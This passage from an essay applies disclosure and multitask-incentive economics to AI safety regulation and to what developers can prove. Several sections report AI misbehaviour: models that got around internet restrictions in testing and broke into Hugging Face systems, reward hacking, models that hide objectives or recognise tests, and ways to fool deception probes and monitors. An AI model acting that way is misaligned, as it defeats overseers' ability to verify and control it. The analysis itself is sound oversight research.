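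Evidence about F would help, but only if it is available fairly reliably. Suppose evidence about G always exists and the developer's own stake is 0.2. Developers then always choose G unless they have at least a 69% chance of being able to prove F. If that chance is 90%, they choose F 85% of the time. The other 15% of the time they gamble on G, because a developer whose G fails can still pass for one that chose F but couldn't prove it.

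### Why a duty to disclose brings F back

Suppose the law requires a developer to show whatever evidence exists, so a developer whose G fails has to reveal the 0. Since G always leaves evidence, only a developer that chose F can be silent, and the regulator assigns a silent developer a value of 4. The developer's expected payoff is therefore 4 from F and 3 from G, whatever its own stake.

When disclosure is voluntary, a silent developer may be hiding a failed G. Silence under mandatory disclosure proves that no evidence exists, so the regulator has no reason to hold it against the developer. Developers with no evidence gain the most from a duty to disclose.

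The duty works even if silence is ambiguous. Suppose evidence about G exists only half the time and the regulator expects G. With voluntary disclosure, silent developers average 2 because they include all those with a proven failure. With mandatory disclosure, the only silent developers are those who never got evidence, and they average 3. A developer that switched to F would then get 4α + 3(1 − α) = 3 + α, which is more than the 3 it gets from G, so even a small stake of its own is enough to make it switch.

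Ben-Porath and colleagues prove this more generally. If the agent has no control over disclosure, observers who see no evidence value the project at the average of the projects that agents choose. An agent gains nothing by picking a project that is worth less than average but easy to prove, because the proof will mostly show that it is worth less. The agent therefore picks the project with the highest average outcome. The same happens if an opponent can get the evidence as easily as the agent can.

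The proof allows the chance that the observer sees the outcome to vary between projects, but for any one project, that chance must not depend on whether the outcome is good or bad. A developer could break this condition by abandoning a test once it starts to go badly, before there is any result to report. Suppose half of all failed G measures escape disclosure in this way. The duty to disclose can then still lead developers to choose F, the better measure, but doesn't guarantee it. If the regulator expects F, developers choose F. But if it expects G, it will assume that any developer that reports nothing has hidden a failure, and developers with an own stake below 3/4 will stay with G.

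A disclosure duty also has to cover everything that matters. In *Mandatory vs. Voluntary ESG Disclosure, Efficiency, and Real Effects*, Aghamolla and An (2021) study a manager who secretly chooses between a clean project and a more profitable but dirtier one. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.) When the law makes the manager disclose environmental results but not expected profits, the manager often picks the clean project even though shareholders as a whole, including those who care about the environment, would prefer the dirtier one.

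The two economists explain on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that voluntary disclosure can lead to too much or too little clean investment, and that which rule serves shareholders better depends on how many of them care about the environment. Their finding shows that a disclosure rule covering one kind of result can pull a hidden choice towards that result. It doesn't show that the mandate is bad for society, because people outside the company may still benefit from the extra clean investment. *The Real Costs of Disclosure* (Edmans, Heinle and Huang, 2013) found a related effect, in which disclosing more hard information draws firms towards improving it at the expense of soft information. A law that required AI developers to report only test results might likewise draw them towards whatever improves those results.

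### What if the regulator can see the choice?

All of this assumes that the developer chooses in secret. That is a strong assumption, since a regulator could ask to see budgets, staffing plans and internal policies.

Suppose the regulator can see which measure a developer chose and knows what each is worth on average. It can still infer failure when a developer that chose G stays silent, but not when one that chose F does, because F never yields evidence. The developer therefore only has to show that it chose F, not that F worked. It gets 4 from F and 3 from G, and the bias disappears at every level of own stake.

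The developer's choice now depends heavily on how much the regulator values F. A developer with an own stake of 0.2 will choose F only if the regulator values it at 2.75 or more. If the regulator values raising doubts in meetings at 2, the developer will choose G even though everyone can see what it is doing.

Officials may have good reason to hold that opinion. Many uncheckable measures can be adopted sincerely or for show, and outsiders can't tell which. Suppose F is worth 4 if the developer means it and 0 if it doesn't, and the regulator considers the two equally likely, so it values F at 2. A sincere developer that cared only about the regulator's estimate would get 2 from F and an average of 3 from G, so it would choose G. If the developer's own stake is α, it gets 4α + 2(1 − α), or 2 + 2α, from F, so it still prefers G if α is below 1/2.

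As sincere developers leave F, a larger share of those still choosing it are doing so for show. The regulator's estimate then falls further, which can drive out more sincere developers. If the estimate reaches 0, F is worth only 4α to a sincere developer, who will choose it only with an own stake above 3/4, the same threshold as when the choice was secret and the regulator expected G. A sincere developer with an own stake of 0.2 will stay with F only if the regulator thinks any given F is at least 69% likely to be genuine.

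Seeing which measure a developer chose therefore helps only to the extent that adopting a measure is evidence that the developer is serious about it. A whistleblower policy is poor evidence because any company can write one. A large, visible commitment of resources is better evidence, and for AI developers the obvious resource is computing power. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI over four years.

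*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers what a regulator would need to see to enforce a commitment to spend a share of compute on safety research. Compute is relatively easy to detect and count, and cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder to tell safety research from capabilities research, and genuine safety research can also make models more capable. A regulator might therefore be able to confirm that a developer spent a fifth of its compute on projects labeled "safety" without knowing how many of them were safety research.

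Gan models a developer that divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, and moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts it to 51%. These figures depend on assumed risks and on the extra compute producing real safety knowledge. If a developer labelled ordinary product research as safety research, the regulator would see the same allocation without the same reduction in risk.

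Making a choice visible can also distort it. Prat (2003), in *The wrong kind of transparency*, distinguishes between information about what an expert did and information about the result. An expert who wants to look able, and whose actions are visible, may ignore useful private knowledge and do what people expect an able expert to do. Decisions made this way are more likely to be wrong, and they make it harder to tell good experts from bad ones. For example, a developer's engineers might have reason to think that an unfamiliar safeguard would suit their system better than the usual one. If the regulator can see the choice but not the reasons for it, the developer may choose the usual safeguard to avoid looking careless.

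Nguyen raises a similar worry in *Transparency is Surveillance*. Building on an argument by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, Nguyen argues that having to explain themselves to the public leads experts to hide their real reasons and invent others that non-experts will accept. The problem should be milder when experts answer to a regulator with technical staff. It would be most serious for measures like F, where the case may rest on engineers' judgment.

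These objections don't restore the case for secrecy. Prat also finds that information about actions and information about consequences can complement each other. A regulator that sees the choice can avoid mistaking F for a failed G. But if it sees only that a developer has adopted F, it doesn't know whether this is the version worth 4.

### Hitting for the fences

Ben-Porath and colleagues found that favoring what can be proved biases choices toward risky options, rather than easy ones such as a routine test that a developer is sure to pass. They call this "hitting for the fences", after the baseball player who swings for a home run when a safer hit would do.

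In this version of the model, each project either meets or misses each of two goals. One goal is harder to meet than the other, whichever project the agent chooses. Evidence about each goal is equally likely to exist, so neither is more provable. The agent shows evidence of success and hides evidence of failure.

For illustration, suppose a developer wants to block casual misuse of its model, which is the easier goal, and attacks by experts, which is the harder one. It can choose between two plans:

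| | Chance of blocking casual misuse | Chance of blocking expert attacks | Goals met on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 90% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Plan 2 | 80% | 20% | 1.0 |

The plans are equally good on average, but the developer always chooses Plan 2. Suppose that evidence about each goal exists half the time and the regulator expects Plan 2. If the developer shows nothing about casual misuse, the regulator still thinks it 67% likely that the safeguards work, because they usually do and the evidence may just be missing. If the developer shows nothing about expert attacks, the regulator puts the chance of success at only 11%. Proof of success therefore raises the regulator's estimate by 33 points for casual misuse and by 89 points for expert attacks, so the developer prefers an extra chance of success against expert attacks.

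The developer will also accept a worse plan for the sake of the harder goal. If Plan 1 had a 95% chance of blocking casual misuse, it would meet 1.05 goals on average, but a developer whose own stake is 0.2 would still choose Plan 2.

The result depends on both sides agreeing on which goal is harder. If one plan had a 70% chance of achieving the first goal and 30% of achieving the second, while the other had 40% and 60%, neither goal would be harder under both plans. The developer would then choose the first plan a third of the time and the second plan otherwise, so that silence about either goal looked equally bad.

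A regulator therefore can't detect a bias towards provable safety measures by looking for trivial achievements. A developer that publishes an impressive result against expert attackers may have worked hard on a difficult problem and still made its system less safe overall by putting too little effort into preventing casual misuse, which would have earned it little credit.

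## What happens when part of safety can never be shown?

Suppose a developer has proved everything it can. The regulator has inspected the encryption, read every test result, and knows that no evidence is missing. It still has to guess how much work went into the measures that leave no proof. In the example of F and G, the developer chose one measure and gave up the other. Most developers do some of each, so they have to decide how to divide their effort.

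### Teachers and builders

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. They begin with a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to drill what the exam covered. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

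In most earlier theories, the worker had a single task, so a stronger reward meant more effort. With several tasks, a reward also changes how the worker divides their attention. The best strength of reward for one task therefore depends on how well the employer can measure the tasks that compete with it.

Sometimes it is best not to reward the measurable part of a job at all. Suppose a homeowner wants a builder to finish on time, which is easy to measure, but also to be courteous, careful and helpful, which is hard to measure. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured qualities, and the builder doesn't mind how he divides his time, any bonus for punctuality will make him focus only on speed. The homeowner should therefore pay a fixed price. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why home renovation contracts rarely reward punctuality, while contracts for commercial buildings, whose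 quality is easier to specify, often do.

The same could happen inside an AI company. Suppose it has ten safety engineers who will work on whatever it asks, and that safety is the number doing checkable work multiplied by the number doing uncheckable work. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. If the company offers a tiny bonus for checkable work, all ten will do it and safety falls to 10 × 0 = 0. Real engineers have their own preferences, so the shift would be smaller.

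A fixed price works only if people do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume they do, because workers may enjoy their jobs up to a point. For an AI developer, the equivalent is its own stake in safety.

### A measure that misses its target

The teachers' bonus didn't cover all of their work. A measure can also be a poor guide to the work it does cover, a problem George Baker analyzed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992). In his model, the worker knows when effort is useful, but the employer's measure counts useful and useless effort the same.

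For example, suppose a regulator pays a developer for each hour that experts spend testing its model. An hour spent on new capabilities is worth 1 to society, and an hour spent on capabilities that have already been thoroughly tested is worth nothing. The developer knows the difference but cares only about the payment, and *h* hours of either kind cost it *h*²/2. If the regulator pays 1 per hour, the full value of a useful hour, the developer does one hour of each. The testing is worth 1 and costs 1, so society gains nothing. If the regulator pays 0.5 per hour, the developer does half an hour of each, for a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.25. The net gain of 0.25 is the most the regulator can achieve with this measure, but it is half the 0.5 that society would gain from one hour on the new capabilities and none on the others.

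So a regulator has two reasons to be careful about rewarding proof of safety. The reward may draw effort away from safety work the regulator can't see, and some of the effort the regulator does see may be useless.

### Dividing effort between two kinds of safety work

A small model with invented numbers shows how far the first problem can go. A developer chooses an amount of checkable effort, *c*, and uncheckable effort, *u*. Safety is *c* + *u*, and each unit is worth 1 to society. The effort costs

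(*c*² + *u*²)/2 + γ*cu*.

γ measures how the two kinds of effort affect each other. If it is positive, doing more of one makes the other harder, perhaps because both need the same staff. If it is negative, doing more of one makes the other easier.

The developer's own stake is 0.6 per unit of safety. The regulator also gives it a reward worth *r* for each unit of safety that the regulator believes in, such as faster approval. The regulator sees *c* and has to guess *u*. In equilibrium the guess is right, but the developer can't raise it by doing more uncheckable work. Its return is therefore 0.6 + *r* on a unit of *c* and only 0.6 on a unit of *u*. It adds effort of each kind until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

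*c* + γ*u* = 0.6 + *r*

*u* + γ*c* = 0.6

A planner would replace the right-hand side of both equations with 1. The next table shows the results for γ = 0.5. Net benefit is safety minus the cost of effort. It excludes the reward, which only transfers value between parties.

| | Checkable effort | Uncheckable effort | Total safety | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.560 |
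| Reward of 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.587 |
| Reward of 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 1.07 | 0.560 |
| Reward of 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1.20 | 0.480 |
| First best | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.667 |

With a reward of 0.4, the developer does 40% more checkable work than the planner would, even though the reward and the developer's own stake together make a unit of checkable effort worth exactly 1 to the developer, the same as to society. This happens because the developer has cut its uncheckable work to 0.13, which frees staff for checkable work. The planner would do much more uncheckable work, making further checkable work harder.

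The reward of 0.4 raises total safety by a third compared with no reward, but it also raises the cost of effort from 0.24 to 0.51, which cancels the gain. A regulator that looked only at total safety would prefer a reward of 0.6, which gives the worst net benefit in the table.

The best reward is 0.2. Each extra unit of checkable effort brings society 0.4 that the developer ignores, but it also displaces γ units of uncheckable effort, each with the same neglected benefit of 0.4. The best reward is the difference:

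*r* = 0.4 − 0.4γ = 0.4(1 − γ).

Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula reduces to this one when the measured task has no random error. This simpler formula holds as long as the developer still does some uncheckable work. The reward should be smaller when the developer can prove less of what matters. If a unit of uncheckable effort were worth 1.5 to society instead of 1, and the developer's own stake in it rose in proportion, the best reward would fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

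With the best reward, checkable effort is 0.67, exactly the first-best level. This follows from the form of the cost function and need not hold in general, but in this model it means that absolute over-investment occurs only when the reward is too strong. The best reward eliminates absolute over-investment but not relative over-investment, because uncheckable effort is still only 0.27, well below 0.67.

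### When does checkable work crowd out the rest?

The next table keeps the reward at 0.4 and changes only γ.

| | γ = 0.5 (competing) | γ = 0 (independent) | γ = −0.5 (supporting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First best, each kind of effort | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Checkable effort | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Uncheckable effort | 0.13 | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| Checkable share of effort | 88% | 63% | 54% |
| Net benefit without the reward | 0.56 | 0.84 | 1.68 |
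| Net benefit with the reward | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.89 |
| Best reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

When the two kinds of effort are independent, the reward raises checkable effort to the first best and leaves uncheckable effort at 0.60, the same as without the reward. The developer's effort is lopsided, but no effort has been lost. When the two kinds of effort support each other, the reward also raises uncheckable effort, from 1.20 to 1.47. Both kinds remain below the first best of 2, and the regulator should offer a larger reward for proof.

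The checkable share is above half in all three columns, so relative over-investment is common. Absolute over-investment is rarer because it requires either that the two kinds of effort compete or that the reward is excessive. At γ = 0, for example, a reward of 0.6 would raise checkable effort to 1.2, above the first best of 1. Competition isn't enough if the reward is small, as in the case with a reward of 0.2.

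Nobody has measured γ for AI developers, so which safety measures compete is a matter of judgment. Competition seems most likely where both kinds of work need the same few experts. A researcher who spends a week documenting a standard test for a regulator can't spend it probing the model for failures nobody has thought of. Time is also short in the weeks before a release.

Computing power is scarce too, but a developer can take it from customers or capability research instead of from other safety projects. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, though Gan notes that this figure relies on best-effort labels for a single week. If the true share is close to that, a developer has plenty of other compute it could use to expand its checkable safety work without cutting the rest of its safety work. Whether it does so depends on whether managers let the safety budget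 grow.

A fixed budget forces the two kinds of effort to compete. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI systems instead of the companies that build them. They prove that an AI system with a fixed resource budget will neglect qualities that its designers want but its evaluators don't score.

They also state that, when all qualities are equally hard to produce, the system over-invests in a scored quality only if evaluators give it more weight than it deserves. That condition is too strict. If a scored quality and an unscored one are equally valuable and share a fixed budget, even a small reward for the scored one pushes effort on it above the first best, because the extra effort must be taken from the other. The same would apply to a developer with a fixed safety budget. But the first best here is only the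 best use of that budget, which may be too small.

Wang and Huang also argue that the scored share will shrink as AI systems get more tools, because each pair of tools can go wrong in its own way. If every pair matters, a system with ten tools has 55 things to check (ten tools and 45 pairs), and one with twenty has 210. Evaluators who could check five things per tool would cover 91% of the first system and 48% of the second. The unchecked half may matter less, since evaluators would presumably start with the worst dangers. Still, the uncheckable part of safety may grow even as tests improve.

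Some measures probably support each other. Detailed records of how a model behaved are checkable, and they also make it easier to follow up a vague suspicion. Anthropic's search of its past test runs for break-ins depended on such records. Other measures have little to do with each other. Encrypting a model's weights takes security engineers, while persuading staff to voice their doubts mainly takes managers' attention.

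Measures can work well together without supporting each other in this sense. A safety test is more valuable if staff feel free to report what it reveals, but running the test doesn't make an open culture any easier to build. The interaction that matters in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is how doing one task changes how hard the other is for the worker, not how much more the employer gains from having both done. A developer that cares about safety will also give some weight to the joint benefit, but only in proportion to its own stake in it.

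### Where does a developer's own stake come from?

In this model, the developer's own stake is its only reason to do uncheckable work. Raising that stake is also more effective than offering a reward, because it increases both checkable and uncheckable work. With γ at 0.5, raising the stake from 0.6 to 0.7 with no reward gives a net benefit of 0.607, while the best possible reward at a stake of 0.6 gives 0.587.

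A developer's fear of accidents adds to its stake only to the extent that the company would bear the harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of AI's potential harms fall on third parties. For those harms, a developer's stake could be far below the 0.6 assumed here.

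Customers can provide part of the incentive to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives travelers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, it damages the agency's reputation rather than the provider's. The provider still has a reason to make its model safer, because agencies will pay more for a chatbot that causes them fewer accidents.

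The provider invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards, so it collects only part of what its customers gain. With subscription fees, its share roughly equals its bargaining power. A provider with 60% of the bargaining power would act as if it had a stake of 0.6 in its customers' gains. Tsoy concludes that the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry. The agencies could collectively afford to pay it to invest more, but they don't do so when each negotiates separately.

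The agencies, by contrast, tend to invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit. They can also train the chatbot further, and lower accident costs help each agency win business from its rivals. When the provider invests more, the agencies cut back, but never by enough to make the chatbots less safe overall.

This mechanism works only for safety that customers can see. In Tsoy's model, the customer firms know how much the provider has invested when they negotiate the fee. If they didn't, uncheckable work would earn the provider nothing extra until they had noticed the difference in accidents and negotiated a new contract. Higher fees therefore resemble the regulator's reward, *r*, more than the provider's own stake in safety. They might even strengthen the incentive to favour checkable work.

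Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks. It covers errors that happen often enough for customers to count them and for more training data to reduce them. The model therefore supports the claim that providers will make chatbots polite and accurate more strongly than the claim that they will guard against a disaster that has never happened.

### Weaker rewards and separate teams

A regulator that can't observe uncheckable effort could offer a smaller reward for proof if it sets that reward itself, as when it decides how much faster to approve a developer with good test results. It doesn't control how customers and investors respond to proof.

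The regulator could also interpret proof differently. So far, its guess about uncheckable effort has not depended on the checkable effort it saw. A more careful regulator would realize that, at γ = 0.5, each extra unit of checkable effort displaces half a unit of uncheckable effort, so it would raise its estimate of safety by only half a unit. A reward of 0.4 per unit of believed safety would then equal 0.2 per unit of checkable effort, which is the best reward. If the two kinds of effort supported each other, the same reasoning would raise the reward, again to the best level.

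So the damage in this model comes from a regulator treating checkable work as a pure addition to safety, as happens under a fixed points system. To correct for this, the regulator has to know roughly what the checkable work displaced. It could ask which projects staff left to produce the evidence.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer can encourage a task it can't measure by restricting activities that compete with it, as when an office bans personal phone calls. A regulator might similarly limit the number of reports it demands in the weeks before a release.

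The other remedy is to give the two kinds of task to different people. In their model of two identical workers, the employer does best by giving one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure. The first worker gets strong incentives, while the second gets weak incentives and somewhat less work. An AI developer could do this by having one team produce evidence for regulators and another look for unexpected problems, with a budget that doesn't depend on the first team's results. In terms of the model, separate teams would bring γ closer to zero.

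Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks. Speed and care, for example, often belong to the same job. AI safety poses a further difficulty because the regulator rewards the company, not the team. Executives who want a better rating can still move people from the team doing uncheckable work to the team doing checkable work, so separating the teams protects uncheckable work only if the company finds the separation hard to reverse.

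Some work that looks uncheckable is only hard to measure, and a regulator can put more effort into measuring it. Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, give the example of a cashier who has to scan items quickly and be warm to customers. When better scanners make speed easier to measure, the cashier becomes more afraid to neglect scanning and less afraid to be cold. In their simulation, the employer should respond by spending less on analyzing scanner data and more on customer feedback. By analogy, as automated safety tests improve, a regulator should move staff from the tests to interviews and site visits, even though the tests give clearer answers.

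Interviews produce a judgment rather than hard evidence, so a developer has to trust the regulator to act on it fairly. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, study a similar problem, in which a bonus depends on a manager's opinion and the firm could refuse to pay it. They find that better objective measures sometimes allow a firm to rely more on opinion, because they make the working relationship more valuable and the firm has more to lose by breaking its word. Good tests might likewise help a regulator and a developer build a relationship in which the regulator's opinion of the company's culture also counts.

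### Why a vaguer rating can be better

Some effort improves a developer's score without making its system safer. Economists call this *window dressing*. For example, a developer might train its model on questions like those in a safety test, so that the model passes the test but behaves no better elsewhere.

Window dressing can persist even when it fools nobody. Suppose it adds 10 points to any developer's score, and the regulator, expecting this, deducts 10 points from everyone. A developer that abstained would still lose the 10 points, so every developer spends resources on window dressing even though none benefits.

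*Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2026) studies how an assessor should report scores in this situation. The assessor sees a noisy score and can publish it exactly or group a range of scores into one band. Buyers then pay what they think the product is worth. Because buyers set the price, the assessor can't weaken the reward for higher scores across the whole range, but it can remove the reward for moving up within a band. Bands work best where scores mainly reflect manipulation.

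When real effort and window dressing affect the scores in different ways, the best rating usually has a single band, at either the top or the bottom of the scale, and reports all other scores exactly. Which end is better depends on what window dressing does to the scores. Suppose it is the cheaper way to raise the average score, so that exact reporting would encourage too much of it:

- If window dressing mainly makes scores more variable, the assessor should band the top scores. Trying out many unusual training tricks might have this effect, since a few would raise the score a lot and others would lower it.
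- If window dressing mainly adds a few points to every score, while real safety research sometimes succeeds brilliantly and sometimes fails, the assessor should band the bottom scores. Researchers then lose less when a project fails, and a great success still stands out.

Reporting all top scores as a single band makes variable results less attractive to developers. Suppose one developer reliably scores 70, and another has an even chance of 50 or 90. With exact scores, both average 70. If the assessor reports every score above 80 only as "above 80", and buyers value that band at 84, the second developer averages (50 + 84)/2 = 67, because its high score now earns less while its low score still counts in full.

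If real effort and window dressing affect scores in exactly the same way, a band can't discourage one without discouraging the other. In that case, exact reporting is best when effort simply shifts all scores upward. An assessor therefore needs to know how developers are gaming a test before it can choose the right band, and a band at the wrong end could make matters worse. With a new AI safety test, the assessor may not know this until several developers have taken it.

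Voluntary disclosure could also undo the rating. Saeedi and Shourideh assume that the assessor controls what buyers learn. If developers have hard evidence of their exact scores, the highest scorers in the band will disclose first, then the next highest, and the band will unravel. To prevent this, the assessor would have to withhold exact scores even from the developers, or regulators and customers would have to agree to treat everyone in the band alike.

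## What can AI developers prove to a regulator today?

Evidence about safety measures comes in degrees, although the models so far divide measures into those a developer can prove and those it can't. A developer may be able to prove that it took a step but not that the step reduced any risk. The table sorts the main kinds of evidence from hardest to softest as of late 2026. The order applies Bull and Watson's definition of hard evidence to AI and is an inference, not an official standard. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe, and *interpretability* is the study of the computations inside an AI model.

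| Evidence | What a regulator can verify | Who can check it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls and access logs | That a control exists, and who used the logged systems | An inspector or security auditor on site | Whether a skilled attacker could get around it |
| Training-compute records | How much computing power a developer used, and when | A cloud provider or data-center operator | What the computing was for |
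| Tests run by outsiders | How a model behaved in those tests | The evaluator, or anyone with the same access | How the model behaves elsewhere |
| Tests run by the developer | How a model behaved, if the report is accurate | Usually only the developer | Also which results are missing |
| Interpretability findings | That a pattern inside the model goes with a certain behavior | Someone with access to the model's weights | Whether researchers have read the pattern correctly |
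| Safety cases | Whether the argument is sound and its sources support it | Expert reviewers | Dangers that the argument overlooks |
| Culture and decision rules | That a rule exists, and sometimes that staff followed it | Assessors who can interview staff | What people would do under pressure |

### Locks, logs and computing power

Security controls most resemble the receipt in Bull and Watson's example. An inspector can examine the encryption on stored weights and read the log of who opened them. But the log must be protected from later editing, and it records only access through the systems that feed it.

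Confirming that a control exists doesn't show that it works. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from 2026. OpenAI restricted internet access during internal testing, but its models got around the restrictions and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At Anthropic, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. An inspector who only checked that the restrictions and monitors were in place would have missed both problems.

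A regulator can get hard evidence that a safeguard is weak more easily than hard evidence that it is strong. A successful attack proves that the safeguard is weak, but a failed attack proves much less, because the attacker may have run out of time or ideas.

As Gan noted, compute records can show how much compute was used more easily than what it was used for. The amount matters mainly because it can determine which developers a law covers. California's SB 53, for example, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, so a developer may be willing to prove its total only in confidence.

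### Tests, safety cases and decision rules

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an API, which lets them send requests and see responses but not examine the developer's own systems. In June 2026, METR (2026) used this kind of access to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR had hoped for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but its tasks weren't hard enough to provide one. It relied partly on a little extra information from Anthropic to conclude that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

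Mathis showed that full disclosure needs only evidence that a sender is at least as good as it really is. Capability tests for dangerous abilities don't provide this kind of evidence, because they show that a model can do at least a certain amount of something harmful. To look safe, the developer needs evidence that the model can do no more than that, which is much harder to produce.

Testing the finished model also misses dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point about models that companies use internally, often long before release. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

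A developer can test every version of a model during training, so its own tests may be more thorough than an outsider's. But its tests are also softer evidence, because a regulator has to take the developer's word for how it ran them and which results it left out.

Safety cases have the same weakness. In one section of a risk report published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that section and agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests, rather than the evidence in the report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly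 speed up research before automating it completely.

As an expert reader, METR could check the logic and catch a counting error in its review, but it couldn't strengthen a weak survey. A regulator with less expertise might have accepted the report as it stood.

Decision rules can look more checkable than they are. If a company publishes a rule that a certain level of danger triggers extra precautions, an inspector can confirm that the rule exists, but someone still has to judge whether the company has reached that level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report's August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

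The best available evidence about a developer's culture probably comes from conversations with its staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. The researchers' accounts of what they learn are testimony, so their value to a regulator depends on how much the regulator trusts the researchers.

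### Why a passed test isn't hard evidence

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that regulators increasingly want proof of things that behavioral tests can't establish, such as the absence of a hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during a test produces the same record as a model without one.

A model can pass a test whether or not it has a hidden objective, whereas Bull and Watson's receipt can exist only if the debtor paid.

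Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party can't reproduce the check under similar conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioral tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a certain ability, treats groups of people differently, or withstands specified disturbances.

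One reply is that partial evidence can still be worth having. Suppose a regulator thinks a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes a certain test. How much a pass should reassure the regulator depends on how often a model with a hidden objective would also pass.

| Chance that a model with a hidden objective passes | Regulator's estimate after a pass |
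|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 8.2% |
| 100% | 10% |

The top row is fully hard evidence. The bottom row is the case in Seth and Sankarapu's argument, where every such model successfully hides its objective, so the test is worthless. Between these extremes, a pass is informative, and a regulator would be wrong to ignore it.

The regulator may not know which row applies, and more tests don't necessarily help. If a model with a hidden objective had an independent 80% chance of passing each of ten tests, ten passes would lower the regulator's estimate of the probability of a hidden objective to 1.2%. But if 80% of such models could recognize every test and the rest could recognize none, a model that passed once would pass all ten, and the estimate would stay at 8.2%. Some models show signs of recognizing tests.

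Seth and Sankarapu compare AI with aircraft and medical devices, whose makers also infer a probability of failure from test results. They argue that engineers know how those products tend to fail, and that physics or chemistry limits what can happen. Nobody has comparable knowledge of advanced AI. That is a good reason to distrust a precise probability of failure, but it doesn't make the tests useless. Researchers can learn something about that probability by deliberately giving a model a hidden objective and seeing whether a test finds it. It is unknown how well this predicts accidental failures.

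### Looking inside the model

As a remedy, Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One technique is a *linear probe*, a simple detector for a pattern in the model's internal activity. In research they cite, these probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

Even with a probe this accurate, most warnings can be wrong when deception is rare. Suppose 100 of a model's 100,000 responses are deceptive. The probe would catch between 95 and 99 of them but also flag 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its warnings would be correct. It would be useful for choosing which responses to investigate, but a warning would be poor proof that a particular response was deceptive.

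Seth and Sankarapu therefore want three kinds of evidence to agree. Besides presenting probe results, a developer would show that disabling certain parts of the model changes the behavior in question and that the relevant pattern appeared during safety training. An independent body would set the minimum standard in advance, and the verifier would publish the outcome even if it couldn't reproduce the developer's findings.

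Seth and Sankarapu's strongest critics say their method would only replace one fragile kind of evidence with another. A developer could train a model to produce the pattern that a probe looks for, even if the pattern had little to do with how the model behaves in use. Seth and Sankarapu concede this, and say that if the method can't be made reliable, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. Verifiers would also need access to a model's weights and internal activity, which current law doesn't give them. Seth and Sankarapu think probes are already practical in secure hardware for models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of checks is not yet practical for the largest models.

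### How hardware can certify a test

Even a well-designed test leaves a regulator wondering whether the developer really ran it on the model that the public uses. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that answers this question. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed and encrypted area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into or alter. An audit works like this:

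1. The developer loads its encrypted model into the sealed area, and the auditor loads the encrypted test. Neither can see what the other has supplied.
2. The hardware computes a *hash* of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters even a small part of the original.
3. It runs the test and produces an overall score.
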